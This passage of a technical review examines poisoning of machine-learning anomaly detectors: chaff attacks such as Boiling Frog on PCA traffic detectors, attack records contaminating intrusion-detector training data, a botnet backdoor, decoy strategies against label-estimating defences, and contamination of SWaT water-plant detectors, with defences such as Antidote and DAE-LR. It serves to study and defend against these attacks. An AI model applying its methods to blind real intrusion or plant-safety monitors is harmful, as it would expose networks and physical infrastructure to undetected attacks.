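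The 2008 abstract gives slightly different figures. Rubinstein and colleagues started from an FNR of 4%. Add-More-If-Bigger doubled it with 4% extra traffic and raised it to 24% with 10% extra. They also used Abilene data, but they do not identify the weeks, and their formula for the chaff lacks the explicit cut-off at zero. Either a different choice of weeks or the missing cut-off could explain why they report 24% rather than 28%. Huang and colleagues, who include Rubinstein and Nelson, quote the 28% figure in their 2011 survey.

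These averages cover floods of one fixed size, which Lakhina and colleagues chose as abnormal for any flow, although the same volume may be far more unusual on a small flow than on a large one. Nelson calls this a conservative assumption and defends it as convenient for comparing detectors. The absolute FNR would differ for larger or smaller floods, so the change in FNR is better evidence.

Adjusting the threshold does not repair the damage. A lower threshold would catch more floods but also raise more false alarms, and Nelson measured this trade-off across all possible thresholds. With 10% chaff from the locally informed attacker, the trade-off was already much worse than on clean data. With 20%, the detector's performance was close to that of raising alerts at random. Rubinstein and colleagues found that keeping more principal components did not protect the detector either.

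### Boiling Frog poisoning

A sudden 10% rise in traffic might make an operator suspicious, but the detector retrains every week, so an attacker can start with a little chaff and add more each week. Nelson and colleagues named this Boiling Frog poisoning, after the folk tale that a frog will stay in water that heats up slowly. Kravchik and Shabtai later used the name in the title of their work on gradual poisoning of neural detectors.

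In the experiments, the operator trains each week's detector on the previous week's traffic, after deleting every interval that the current detector flags. The first detector trains on clean data. The attacker then uses Add-More-If-Bigger, adjusting its strength so that average traffic on the attacked links grows by a constant factor each week. As with the centroid detector, any added traffic that isn't flagged makes the next detector accept more.

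Nelson tested weekly growth of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. At 15%, the FNR rose from 3.67% to more than 70% after three weeks. At 5% it reached 50% in the same time, and at 2% it passed 50% within ten weeks. Deleting flagged intervals offered little protection. Under the three slower schedules, the detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff each week. Under the 15% schedule it rejected much more at first, but after a month that rate had also fallen to about 5%.

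*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a preliminary paper on the same attacks, says the method greatly reduces chaff in exchange for a moderately longer campaign. The size of the reduction depends on whether one measures the final traffic level or the largest weekly increase. An attacker who wants 50% evasion from a single week of poisoning must raise traffic by about 18%. Growth of 5% a week compounds to about 16% after three weeks, so the final level is only slightly lower, but the largest weekly increase is just 5%, which an operator could more easily mistake for ordinary growth.

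The comparison is approximate because Nelson tested Boiling Frog on simulated traffic. Over the six months of Abilene data, traffic patterns changed so much that the PCA detector often performed poorly from one week to the next, even without an attacker. So Nelson generated traffic with fixed daily and weekly cycles, random noise and occasional harmless anomalies. Chaff could not push a link beyond its real capacity. Nelson argues that a detector that fails under these favourable conditions would probably fail on real traffic too.

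The simulation shows that gradual poisoning can work, but it is weaker evidence of how long an attacker would need on a live network. Real changes in traffic could hide the chaff, or turn the components away from the target flow and undo some of the attacker's work. Such changes also raise doubts about the detector itself. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues studied a week of traffic from Abilene and the European backbone Geant and found PCA difficult to tune for practical use. According to Nelson, they also showed how routing outages can distort what the detector learns as normal, even without an attacker.

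### A robust form of PCA

PCA is easy to poison because it relies on variance, which squares every deviation, so a few extreme readings can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. Antidote, the defence by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, replaces variance with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the MAD is 1. If an attacker changes the 5 to 500, the MAD is still 1, while the standard deviation rises from 1.4 to 199.

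An attacker must control half of the data to move the MAD as far as they like, and no measure of spread of this type tolerates more contamination. Antidote also measures deviations from a version of the median for data with many features, so chaff cannot easily move the centre either.

A standard matrix calculation gives the direction with the largest variance, but no comparable shortcut exists for the MAD. Antidote therefore uses PCA-Grid, a search method by Croux and colleagues (2007). It starts with one direction and tries a range of angles between that direction and each link's axis. It keeps the angle that gives the largest MAD, then repeats the search over a narrower range. After finding a component, it removes that direction from the data and searches for the next one.

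The threshold had to change as well. The original formula assumes normally distributed residuals, but the measured residuals included more extreme values than a normal distribution would predict. With PCA-Grid, the old formula set the threshold so low that the detector would have flagged too much normal traffic. Antidote instead uses the median and MAD of the residuals to fit a Laplace distribution, in which extreme values are more likely. A few poisoned intervals barely change the median and MAD, so they have little effect on the threshold.

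At any given volume of chaff, floods escaped Antidote about half as often as they escaped the original detector, so the locally informed attacker's success at 10% chaff would fall from 28% to around 14%. Antidote also kept a much better balance between missed attacks and false alarms. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) also emphasises its lower false-alarm rate after poisoning.

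On clean data, Antidote's overall trade-off between detection and false alarms was slightly worse than ordinary PCA's, by a margin that Nelson considers insignificant. Nelson measured this difference on a pair of weeks chosen because they suited ordinary PCA. At 5% chaff, Antidote was already ahead. At 10%, it did better on most of the 144 flows, and both detectors performed very well on the flows where ordinary PCA kept a small lead.

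Antidote also slowed Boiling Frog poisoning. With chaff growing by 1% or 2% a week, its FNR was still below 20% after ten weeks, whereas ordinary PCA's had passed 50% at 2% growth. At 5% and 15% growth, evasion peaked after a few weeks and then declined, because Antidote detected more of the growing chaff and removed it from the next training set. Under the slower schedules it rejected only about 9% of the chaff each week, so the attacker could still make some progress.

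The three attacks also ranked differently by effectiveness. The globally informed attack, the most effective against ordinary PCA, had the least effect on Antidote because Nelson designed it to increase variance, which Antidote does not measure. Random chaff kept its effect. It shifts roughly half of the intervals by the same amount, so the data form two large groups, and neither is a small set of outliers that a median could withstand. Even so, random chaff did far less harm to Antidote than the better-informed attacks did to ordinary PCA.

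All three attackers designed their chaff for another detector, so the halved FNR doesn't measure how well Antidote would resist an attacker who knew about the change. Nelson leaves open what the worst-case attack on Antidote would be, but thinks no poisoning strategy is likely to disable the detector completely, because its estimates are robust.

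## Attack traffic in the training data of network intrusion detectors

The attackers on Abilene added harmless traffic tailored to one later flood. Network detectors can also fail because their training data contain real attacks, which need no special design and often get there by accident.

### How attack records get in

When a team records a week of traffic to train a detector on what is normal, it also records any intrusion under way that week. Nkashama and colleagues (2024) list unnoticed attacks, misconfigured equipment and adversaries who inject malicious records among the sources of contamination. These adversaries may want to weaken the detector in general or to create a backdoor that lets a particular later intrusion through. Wong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Robustness of ML-Enhanced IDS to Stealthy Adversaries* that nobody can record a baseline completely free of malicious activity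 outside controlled experiments.

Researchers measure the effect by adding attack records S at random to the training data D, which gives D ∪ S. The result is the same whether an intruder injected S or an engineer overlooked it. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) therefore treat sensor faults, labelling errors and deliberate poisoning as one problem in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*.

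A random sample of all attack types is a poor model of both accidental contamination and deliberate poisoning. An unnoticed botnet would leave thousands of botnet records in the training data and perhaps no other attack records, while a deliberate attacker would inject the type of attack they planned to use later.

### A detector that retrains on what it missed

In an early study, *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection Under Adversarial Contamination*, Madani and Vlajic (2018) examined detectors that keep retraining because normal traffic drifts. The detector's own classifications helped determine which attacks entered the training data. According to their conference slides, the detector first trains on normal records and then classifies a batch of normal and malicious ones. A selection rule adds records from that batch to the training set, preferring those the detector classified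 with high confidence. The detector then retrains, and the cycle repeats.

Any attack that the detector misses can enter the next training set as normal traffic. The attacker only needs to keep sending existing attacks, some of which go undetected. This is a black-box contamination attack, since it requires no knowledge of the detector and no access to the archive.

When a detector retrains on all the records it accepts as normal, its false negative rate limits how much attack traffic enters the training data. Suppose a batch holds 9,000 normal records and 1,000 attacks. If the detector raises no false alarms and misses 10% of the attacks, 100 of them enter the new data and make up 1.1% of it. If it misses 30%, they make up 3.2%. False alarms also do harm, because they remove normal records that the detector needs to follow drift.

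Madani and Vlajic compared an autoencoder with a detector based on PCA, the method that the Abilene attackers poisoned. The autoencoder had hidden layers of 50, 10 and 50 units, and they report that attacks made up just under 2% of its training set. They also report that it beat the PCA detector by more than 15% in detection accuracy and that its detection stayed more stable under contamination.

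That last figure is a result of the experiment, whereas later studies set the amount of contamination in advance. An autoencoder that misses fewer attacks at the start also trains on fewer of them, so its stability may reflect its initial accuracy rather than a greater tolerance of bad records. Separating these explanations would require training both detectors on the same contaminated data.

The source of Madani and Vlajic's data is also slightly unclear. They name NSL-KDD, a cleaned version of an old set of simulated network traffic, but they trained on 812,814 normal records. The NSL-KDD set that Nkashama and colleagues used has only 148,517 records in total, so Madani and Vlajic presumably used a larger edition.

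### Six deep detectors at fixed doses

In 2022, Nkashama and colleagues trained each of six deep detectors on half of a dataset's benign records plus enough attack records to reach a contamination rate of 0%, 5%, 8% or 12%. Their 2024 protocol defines this rate as a share of the whole training set, so a rate of 12% with 1,000 benign records requires 137 attack records, compared with 120 under Ozbek and colleagues' definition of the budget.

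Every test label was correct, and no record injected into the training data appeared in the test set. Nkashama and colleagues set aside 20% or 40% of the attacks as the pool for contamination and tested on the remaining attacks and the other half of the benign records. The proportion of attacks in the test set therefore did not change with the amount of contamination. They repeated every experiment 20 times with new random splits.

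Like Ozbek and colleagues, they used correctly labelled data to set the threshold, choosing the value that gave the highest F1 on a fifth of the test set.

The table gives the average F1 at 0% and 12% contamination. The last row gives the F1 of a detector that raises an alert on every record, calculated from the proportions of attack records in the test sets.

| Detector | What it scores | KDDCUP | NSL-KDD | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
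|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | Reconstruction error of an autoencoder | 0.938 → 0.699 | 0.941 → 0.811 | 0.630 → 0.420 |
| DUAD | The same, after repeatedly reselecting the training data by clustering | 0.966 → 0.880 | 0.917 → 0.915 | 0.675 → 0.437 |
| DAGMM | Likelihood under a mixture of normal distributions | 0.938 → 0.407 | 0.860 → 0.777 | 0.417 → 0.159 |
| DSEBM | A learned "energy" that is high for unusual records | 0.967 → 0.925 | 0.934 → 0.785 | 0.329 → 0.318 |
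| ALAD | Reconstruction error inside a generative adversarial network | 0.947 → 0.826 | 0.894 → 0.837 | 0.495 → 0.350 |
| NeuTraLAD | How well learned transformations of a record resemble it but not one another | 0.937 → 0.817 | 0.944 → 0.821 | 0.617 → 0.248 |
| Alert on every record | None | 0.37–0.44 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.33–0.39 |

DAGMM on KDDCUP had the largest drop in performance. Its FNR rose from 3% to 61%, and its F1 ended up no better than that of a detector that always raises an alert. Its results also varied widely between runs, with a mean F1 of 0.763 and a standard deviation of 0.209 at 5% contamination. DUAD's performance on NSL-KDD barely dropped. DSEBM's F1 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 fell by only 0.011, but it was already low on clean data, at 0.329.

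Nearly half the records in NSL-KDD are attacks, so even a detector that flags everything scores about 0.7 there (last row), which makes DAGMM's fall on that dataset look milder than it is. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the contaminated DAGMM and NeuTraLAD scored well below the last row. A full threshold search would have prevented this, because the lowest threshold flags everything. The search evidently did not go that far, so these two falls probably overstate the damage.

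About 80% of the records in KDDCUP are attacks, so Nkashama and colleagues swapped the labels to make the majority class normal. The detectors in the KDDCUP column therefore learned attack traffic as normal, and the contaminating records were benign connections. The column still measures how a minority class affects a model of the majority, but not how attacks in the training data affect a model of benign traffic.

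CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is more recent, with 16 million records from a simulated complex network, and Nkashama and colleagues consider it more realistic. Every detector did worse on it, even without contamination. In a two-dimensional projection, Nkashama and colleagues found that infiltration attacks, which come from inside the network, overlapped heavily with benign traffic. In 2024, they added two datasets from networks of connected devices. On one of them, CIC-IoT23, NeuTraLAD was the best detector on clean data, with an F1 of 0.852, but it lost more than 30% at 12% contamination.

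### One attack type at 1%

A combined score for all attacks can hide changes in how well each type is detected, so Nkashama and colleagues also measured how often the autoencoder classified each type of traffic correctly on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. After training with 5% of randomly chosen attacks, it recognised less of the benign traffic but caught more of the infiltration and SQL injection attacks, although it still caught few of them.

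They then contaminated the training data with a single attack type at a rate of 1%. F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.57 with distributed denial-of-service records, to 0.50 with denial-of-service records and to 0.53 with botnet records. After training on data that included the botnet records, the autoencoder detected no botnet attacks.

This is a complete backdoor made from unaltered records. The attacker needs no gradient or knowledge of the model and only has to choose the right type of record. However, 1% is still a lot of traffic. Half of the benign records in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 come to about 6.7 million, so if the experiment used the whole dataset, 1% would be nearly 70,000 botnet records.

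### Why an autoencoder learns to accept attacks

An autoencoder's training objective is the average reconstruction error over all its training records. If a share α of them are attacks, the objective is

L = (1 − α) × L_normal + α × L_attack

where L_normal and L_attack are the average errors on the two kinds of record. Both terms count as costs. Nothing in the formula rewards the network for reconstructing attacks badly, although detection depends on its doing so.

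Suppose the network reconstructs normal records with an error of 0.01 and attacks with an error of 0.5. If attacks make up 5% of the data, then

L = 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0345

and the attacks account for 72% of it. Further training can reduce the total most by reconstructing them better. If the error on attacks falls to 0.05 while the error on normal records rises to 0.012, L drops to 0.0139. By its own objective the network has improved, but the attacks now score only four times as high as normal records instead of 50 times. With a threshold of 0.06, they would no longer raise an alert.

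Early in training, the network reconstructs all records badly and the errors are similar in size, so normal records, which are the majority, contribute most of the loss and the network learns them first. *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a common strategy that relies on this "inlier priority" and on contamination being low. This strategy works best if training stops before the network has learned the rarer records too. Attacks that closely resemble one another, as many automated ones do, are probably easier to learn than the same number of varied ones.

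DAGMM fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions and has no explicit way to handle outliers, so it shifts some of the probability towards contaminating records. Nkashama and colleagues say this leaves some normal records in low-density regions, where they look anomalous.

Attack traffic in the training data does not always harm autoencoders. Wong and colleagues trained an autoencoder-based detector on network activity, varying the proportion that was malicious, and found it robust. Nkashama and colleagues' results differ greatly between datasets, so differences in the traffic or the attacks may explain the disagreement between the two studies.

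### Keeping the codes close together

Nkashama and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2024 that changes the training objective. With z for the code of a record x and x̂ for its reconstruction, their autoencoder, DAE-LR, minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z − c‖²

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second penalises codes far from a centre c, which the network learns along with its weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to gather normal records into a dense group around c and leave anomalies scattered. In a test on synthetic data, using the average code as the centre produced more false alarms than learning the centre.

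The penalty applies to every training record, so it also pulls injected attacks towards c. It can help only if the normal majority determines where c lies and the network cannot easily map the attacks into the same small region.

At 12% contamination, DAE-LR had a much higher F1 than the standard autoencoder in the same study:

| Dataset | Standard autoencoder | DAE-LR |
|---|---|---|
| KDDCUP | 0.699 | 0.933 |
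| NSL-KDD | 0.813 | 0.918 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.234 | 0.420 |

On clean data, the penalty raised F1 slightly on two of the datasets and lowered it from 0.942 to 0.924 on NSL-KDD.

A comparison with the 2022 study makes these gains harder to interpret. The autoencoder in that study already penalized the size of its codes, which amounts to fixing c at zero. Its results on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 match those of DAE-LR in 2024 to the last decimal, including the standard deviations, at every rate of contamination. Yet its KDDCUP results reappear in 2024 under the standard autoencoder. The same earlier model's results therefore seem to be reported as the baseline on one dataset and as the improved method on another, so the figures cannot show how much the learned centre contributes.

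DUAD's near-perfect result on NSL-KDD is uncertain because, in 2024, its scores under contamination appear under DUAD-LR, the version with a penalty, while standard DUAD's score falls from 0.926 to 0.787. DUAD's apparent resistance to contamination may therefore have come from a penalty as well as from its clustering.

### Guessing the labels during training

Latent outlier exposure, the method that Qiu and colleagues proposed, tries to learn from the attacks in the training data instead of merely limiting their influence. It gives each record x_i a label y_i, which is 0 for normal and 1 for anomalous, and minimises

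Σ [(1 − y_i) × L_n(x_i) + y_i × L_a(x_i)]

L_n is the detector's ordinary loss, which is low for records it treats as normal, while L_a is low for records it treats as anomalous. For example, if L_n is the squared distance from a centre, L_a can be one divided by that squared distance, so that minimising it pushes a record away from the centre.

The labels are unknown, so the method estimates them during training. The user supplies an assumed share of anomalies, α. In each batch, the method ranks the records by L_n − L_a, labels the top share α as anomalous and the rest as normal, and updates the model's parameters with those labels fixed. A softer version sets y_i to 0.5 for suspected anomalies, which gives both losses equal weight. After training, the detector scores new records with L_n alone, because future anomalies may differ from those in the training data.

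Qiu and colleagues compared the method with training on everything and with a baseline called Refine, which drops the top share α of each batch. They tested 30 tabular datasets at 10% contamination, two of them intrusion datasets derived from KDD. With NeuTraLAD as the detector, the F1 scores included:

| Dataset | Train on everything | Refine | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD | 0.959 | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
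| KDDRev | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.891 | 0.986 |
| Thyroid (medical) | 0.434 | 0.551 | 0.824 | 0.824 |

The method almost doubled F1 on the thyroid data. Contamination had done little harm on the intrusion data, so the method had little to correct, and on KDDRev the hard labels made the detector much worse. When a hard label wrongly marks a normal record as an anomaly, it trains the network to push normal records away. Qiu and colleagues warn of this risk.

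The contamination in these tests was probably milder than it would be in a real archive. Qiu and colleagues made it by taking anomalies from the test set and adding noise with the same variance as the anomalies. The noise reduced leakage between the test and training data, but it also kept the detector from training on exact examples of the attacks it would face. Nkashama and colleagues injected unaltered records, and their NeuTraLAD lost 12 points of F1 on KDDCUP at 12% contamination, while Qiu and colleagues' NeuTraLAD lost 2.4 points on KDD at 10%. Other differences between the experiments may also contribute to this gap.

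The user must also guess α. On an image dataset, the version with hard labels lost at most 1.4% in a measure of ranking quality when the guess was off by five percentage points. This suggests that small errors do little harm, but an attacker chooses how much to inject and has no reason to stay near the user's guess.

### Successors with fewer assumptions

Later methods extend this approach or avoid guessing α. *RoCA* (2025) adds a term for suspected anomalies to the training loss of a time-series detector, because nobody had verified latent outlier exposure on time series or on uncontaminated data. *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (2026) describes an image method that needs no estimate of the contamination. It treats the contaminated set as normal, but adds a few labelled anomalies and some synthetic ones to teach the network what to reject. To use this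 method for intrusion detection, an operator would need confirmed attacks, which might not resemble the ones an intruder had planted.

Masakuna and colleagues filter training data by tracking how an autoencoder's reconstructions change early in training. In each of the first ten rounds, they compute the cosine similarity between each record and its reconstruction, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction. They then take the standard deviation of each record's round-to-round changes in similarity. They expect anomalies to have unusual values, so they run a standard outlier detector on these standard deviations and remove the flagged records before training the final model.

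Masakuna and colleagues report that, across eight detectors and ten datasets, their method raised F1 by an average of 11.2% while keeping at least 90% of the normal records. The method also removes records from data that contain no anomalies, because it always looks for the most unusual ones. On a simulated intrusion dataset, it had difficulty separating attacks from normal traffic. It was also ineffective on highly contaminated data, which they attribute to their assumption that anomalies are rare.

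### When the attacker chooses the records

The training methods that estimate labels or discard records all assume that anomalies are few and look different from normal data. Researchers have mostly tested them under those conditions. According to *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025), studies typically consider contamination of 0% to 20%. The experiments above also used records that were not selected to defeat the method.

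An attacker can choose records that look normal. *Chronic Poisoning against Machine Learning Based IDSs Using Edge Pattern Detection* (2018) presents an algorithm that generates points close to attack data that the current classifier still accepts as normal. The attacker gradually adds these to the training data to move the classifier's boundary. In experiments on three real network datasets, the attack worked against several common learning algorithms and a practical intrusion detector. The experiments predate latent outlier exposure and its successors, so they don't show how well those methods would resist the attack. But points chosen this way rank low on any anomaly score similar to the classifier's, so a method that labels only the highest-ranking records as anomalous would probably miss them.

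A fixed α also leaves the method vulnerable to an attacker who can write directly to an archive. Suppose the archive holds 1,000 records, including 30 records of the planned intrusion and 50 decoys, all inserted by the attacker. The operator assumes that 5% of the records are anomalous, so the method labels 50 as anomalous. The decoys are far stranger than any real traffic, so they receive all 50 labels, and the detector trains on the 30 intrusion records as normal. Raising α to 10% would provide enough labels for the intrusion records too, but the method would then label at least 20 normal records as anomalous, and the attacker could add more decoys. Qiu and colleagues did not test their method against decoys.

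DUAD selects low-variance clusters as normal, on the assumption that anomalies vary more. This makes it vulnerable to an attacker who injects many nearly identical records, because those records would form a low-variance cluster.

In Madani and Vlajic's retraining loop, the attacker does not have to select the poisoned records. Attacks enter the training set only if the detector has already classified them as normal, so the ones that look most abnormal are kept out. A method that searches for obvious outliers then has to find the poison among attacks that the previous detector missed.

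The botnet experiment comes closest to directly testing DAE-LR's approach. Nkashama and colleagues ran it with only 1% contamination on their 2022 autoencoder, which already penalised the size of its codes. They later published this autoencoder's results on that dataset as DAE-LR's results. Despite the penalty, the autoencoder learned to accept every botnet attack in the test set.

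## Eleven water-plant detectors trained on contaminated data

Nkashama and colleagues tested only deep detectors, and only on network traffic. In August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues ran a similar experiment on sensor readings from a water treatment plant. Nine of their eleven detectors use older, simpler methods. Contaminated training data hardly affected some of these, while others failed after the attacker added less than an hour of attack readings.

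### The Secure Water Treatment dataset

The readings come from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. In *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) describe a six-stage process that filters five gallons of water a minute. They ran it continuously for 11 days and recorded 51 sensors and actuators (mostly pumps and valves) once a second. The plant ran normally for the first seven days. Over the last four, the researchers launched 36 attacks by intercepting messages on the plant's network and changing the sensor values before they reached the controllers. iTrust, which operates the plant, lists 41 attacks on its *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page.

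In one attack, Goh and colleagues shut off a pump and held the reported level of the first tank at 700 millimetres for 12 minutes to make the tank overflow. The readings took nearly two hours to settle afterwards. The researchers logged when each attack started and ended, which let them label every record as normal or attack.

Ozbek and colleagues dropped seven columns that never changed, which left 44 features. Ten of their detectors score one record at a time. For these, they randomly split 449,919 records into training (70%), validation (15%) and test (15%) sets, keeping the share of attacks at 12.14% in each. The detectors trained only on the normal records in the training set, about 276,700 of them. The attacker could draw from the roughly 38,200 attack records in that set.

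Ozbek and colleagues say they combined the normal-period and attack-period files. But their totals, 395,298 normal records and 54,621 attack records, match the attack-period file alone. *Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) reports 449,919 readings in that file, 54,621 of them attacks, and *DKD-KAN* (2026), which used only that file, reports the same two counts. So the "normal" training records probably all come from the four days of attacks.

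If so, the clean baseline may not be entirely clean. Kravchik and Shabtai point out in *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) that the plant takes a long time to return to its usual cycle after an attack. Two hours of recovery produce 7,200 records labelled normal. A random 70% of them, about 5,000, would enter the training data, which is more than the smallest amount of poisoned data in the experiment.

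### Budgets in minutes

The grey-box attacker can change only the training archive. Ozbek and colleagues tested random injection, injection of the attack records nearest to the clean average, and clipped noise. Because the plant logs one record a second, each budget, as a share of the clean training records, corresponds to a length of time:

| Budget | Records | Length of recording | Share of the attack pool if injected |
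|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,767 | 46 minutes | 7% |
| 3% | 8,301 | 2.3 hours | 22% |
| 5% | 13,835 | 3.8 hours | 36% |
| 10% | 27,670 | 7.7 hours | 72% |

An engineer who overlooked a single event could easily leave 46 minutes of attack data in an archive. Nearly eight hours would require a serious failure of record-keeping or an intruder with a large stock of recordings. Ozbek and colleagues describe the pool as a resource for the experiment and don't assume a real attacker would have one.

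Under the nearest-to-average strategy, the attacker at 1% contamination adds only the 7% of attack records that look most like normal operation (last column). At 10%, the attacker adds 72% of the attack records and leaves out only the most extreme ones, so the strategy is much like random injection.

### Losses by detector

Ozbek and colleagues ran each combination of detector, strategy and budget with three random seeds, giving 396 contaminated runs, and did another 33 runs on clean data. A detector's largest loss is its biggest fall in average F1 under any of the 12 combinations of strategy and budget, and its lowest F1 is its clean F1 minus that loss.

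| Detector | Basis of the score | Clean F1 | Clean FNR | Largest loss | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-based outlier detection (ABOD) | Spread of the angles to 10 neighbours | 0.874 | 0.201 | 0.674 | 0.200 |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | Density compared with that around 20 neighbours | 0.876 | 0.137 | 0.660 | 0.216 |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 0.226 | 0.648 | 0.200 |
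| LSTM autoencoder (LSTM-AE) | Error in rebuilding 30 successive records | 0.881 | 0.203 | 0.442 | 0.439 |
| Autoencoder (AE) | Error in rebuilding one record | 0.867 | 0.203 | 0.302 | 0.565 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor (CBLOF) | Distance to clusters, and their size | 0.754 | 0.387 | 0.182 | 0.572 |
| Minimum covariance determinant (MCD) | Distance from a centre fitted without the outermost records | 0.726 | 0.321 | 0.126 | 0.600 |
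| One-class support vector machine (SVM) | Position relative to a boundary around the data | 0.814 | 0.292 | 0.068 | 0.746 |
| PCA | Error after keeping 90% of the variance | 0.813 | 0.308 | 0.045 | 0.768 |
| Histogram-based outlier score (HBOS) | Rarity of each feature's value | 0.771 | 0.343 | 0.007 | 0.764 |
| Isolation forest | Random splits needed to isolate the record | 0.733 | 0.416 | 0.000 | 0.733 |

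The best detectors on clean data degraded most. Random injection at 1%, the smallest budget, cut F1 from 0.876 to 0.398 for LOF, from 0.848 to 0.335 for KNN, from 0.874 to 0.305 for ABOD and from 0.881 to 0.440 for LSTM-AE. The plain autoencoder's F1 fell gradually and was lowest at 10%.

A detector that flagged every test record would have an F1 of 0.217, because 12.14% of the records are attacks. At their worst, LOF, KNN and ABOD did no better than that. Each missed more than 70% of attack records in at least one setting, so they weren't flagging everything.

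Isolation forest never fell below its clean F1, but even on clean data it missed 42% of attack records. The four most stable detectors, meaning those that changed least under contamination, all missed more attacks on clean data than LOF, KNN, ABOD or either autoencoder.

Noise did little harm to any detector, partly because it was small. Adding noise of 0.15 standard deviations to 10% of the records raises a feature's variance by 0.10 × 0.15², or about 0.2%. Ozbek and colleagues tested only that magnitude and caution that the result does not extend to coordinated or persistent falsification of sensors.

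### Neighbours and averages

KNN is the simplest example of why a small amount of contamination can be enough to hide an attack. It measures the distance from a new record to the fifth-nearest training record, so it misses an attack once five training records resemble that attack, even if thousands of others do not.

The 12-minute attack on the first tank produced 720 records. A random split puts about 504 of them in the attacker's pool and 108 in the test set. At a 1% budget, the attacker injects about 36 of the 504. KNN trains on a random sample of 50,000 records to save computation. If Ozbek and colleagues draw this sample from the contaminated archive, it includes six or seven of the 36. Readings from a single attack tend to be similar, so many of the 108 test records would have five injected records nearby.

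LOF compares the density of training records around a new record with the density around its 20 nearest neighbours. A lone record in an empty region scores high. Once the attacker has put a group of records there, the new record and its neighbours lie in equally dense surroundings, and the score drops. Supplying 20 neighbours is harder than supplying five, but the longer attacks would provide enough records. The attacks average 25 minutes. Goh and colleagues say they lasted between a few minutes and an hour, while the survey *SoK* (2023) says they could last several hours. A single four-hour attack would supply about a quarter of all attack records, so hiding it would lower F1 correspondingly.

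ABOD works on a similar principle. The training records all lie in roughly the same direction from an isolated record, so the angles between them vary little. Injecting records around the isolated one makes the angles vary more, as they do for a record in the middle of normal data.

The most stable detectors don't depend on a few neighbours. Isolation forest builds each of its 100 trees from 256 records. At a 1% budget, two or three of these are attack records, usually from different attacks, so a new attack record still needs few random splits to separate it. At 10%, a tree contains about 23 attack records, drawn from 36 attacks of unequal length.

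HBOS divides the range of each feature into ten bins and counts the training records in each. A bin that was empty before contamination and now holds 1% of the records is still sparse. Injected records can hide an attack from PCA only if they add enough variance in one direction for PCA to keep that direction, and random records from many different attacks spread their variance over many directions.

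Ozbek and colleagues attribute the stability of these detectors to their more aggregated view of the data. That probably also explains why they miss more attacks than the other detectors when the training data is clean. HBOS, for example, scores each feature separately, so it cannot flag a tank reported as full while its inlet valve is closed if both readings are common on their own.

MCD fits this pattern less well. It estimates the centre and spread of the data from their most compact part to ignore outliers, much as Antidote uses medians, but it lost 0.126, almost three times as much as ordinary PCA. Part of this may be chance, because its clean results already varied between seeds, which Ozbek and colleagues attribute to training on a subsample.

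### The two neural detectors

The plain autoencoder and PCA both reconstruct a record and measure the error, but the autoencoder lost nearly seven times as much F1. One likely reason is that the autoencoder has enough capacity to learn both injected attacks and normal operation. Its layers have 256, 128 and 64 units, and a record has only 44 features, so the network doesn't have to compress its input.

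Its loss might have been larger without the tuning. Ozbek and colleagues tried 426 configurations of the autoencoder and 216 of LSTM-AE, then ranked the finalists on the validation set by a score that combined clean F1 with F1 under 10% nearest-to-average injection. No test data leaked into the choice, but they selected the neural detectors partly for their resistance to one of the three strategies. Among the simpler methods, they tuned only PCA and the SVM and left the rest at or near their default settings. KNN might withstand 1% injection much better if it measured the distance to the five-hundredth neighbour, though perhaps with a lower clean score. The ranking therefore applies to these configurations and not to whole families of detectors, as Ozbek and colleagues stress.

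LSTM-AE also used a different data split. It trained on the first 70% of the week of normal operation, in chronological order, and its test attacks came from the second half of the attack period. But the attacker still drew from the random 70% of all attack records, which includes records from that second half, so some of the test attack records must also have been in the training data. If the normal file has 495,000 records, this overlap is about 6% of the test attacks at a 1% budget and 63% at 10%.

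This overlap doesn't seem to explain the damage, because LSTM-AE's F1 had already fallen to its lowest value, about 0.44, at 1% contamination, and injecting ten times as many records didn't lower it further. Unless Ozbek and colleagues put the sampled records back in time order, each window of 30 also mixed unrelated moments from different attacks. The network apparently learned enough from the values alone to accept real attacks as normal.

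### Records one second apart

A similar problem affects the other ten detectors. A random split can put one second of an attack in the pool and the next second in the test set. Ozbek and colleagues acknowledge that the split can separate neighbouring moments, but don't estimate the effect. Readings such as tank levels hardly change in a second, so many test attacks probably had a near-copy in the contaminated training data. That would exaggerate the harm contamination does to KNN, LOF and ABOD, the detectors most sensitive to near-copies.

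The split may also have inflated the same detectors' scores on clean data, since most normal test records had normal training records from a second or two before and after. If so, their fall was measured from a baseline that was too high. The collapse is still real despite both effects, and an operator should expect it if an intruder injects recordings of an attack and later repeats that attack closely. It is much weaker evidence about whether injecting one attack hides a different one.

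To find that out, researchers could inject records from half of the 36 attacks and test on the other half. SWaT is less suitable for the opposite question, whether recordings of an attack hide a later repetition of it, because nobody repeated the attacks. *SoK* calls the dataset nearly useless for judging how well a detector recognises a specific class of attack. It also notes that a single alert at any point during an attack lasting minutes or hours is arguably enough. Ozbek and colleagues count every second separately, so a detector that catches only the first minute of an hour-long attack scores badly, although it would have warned the operators in time.

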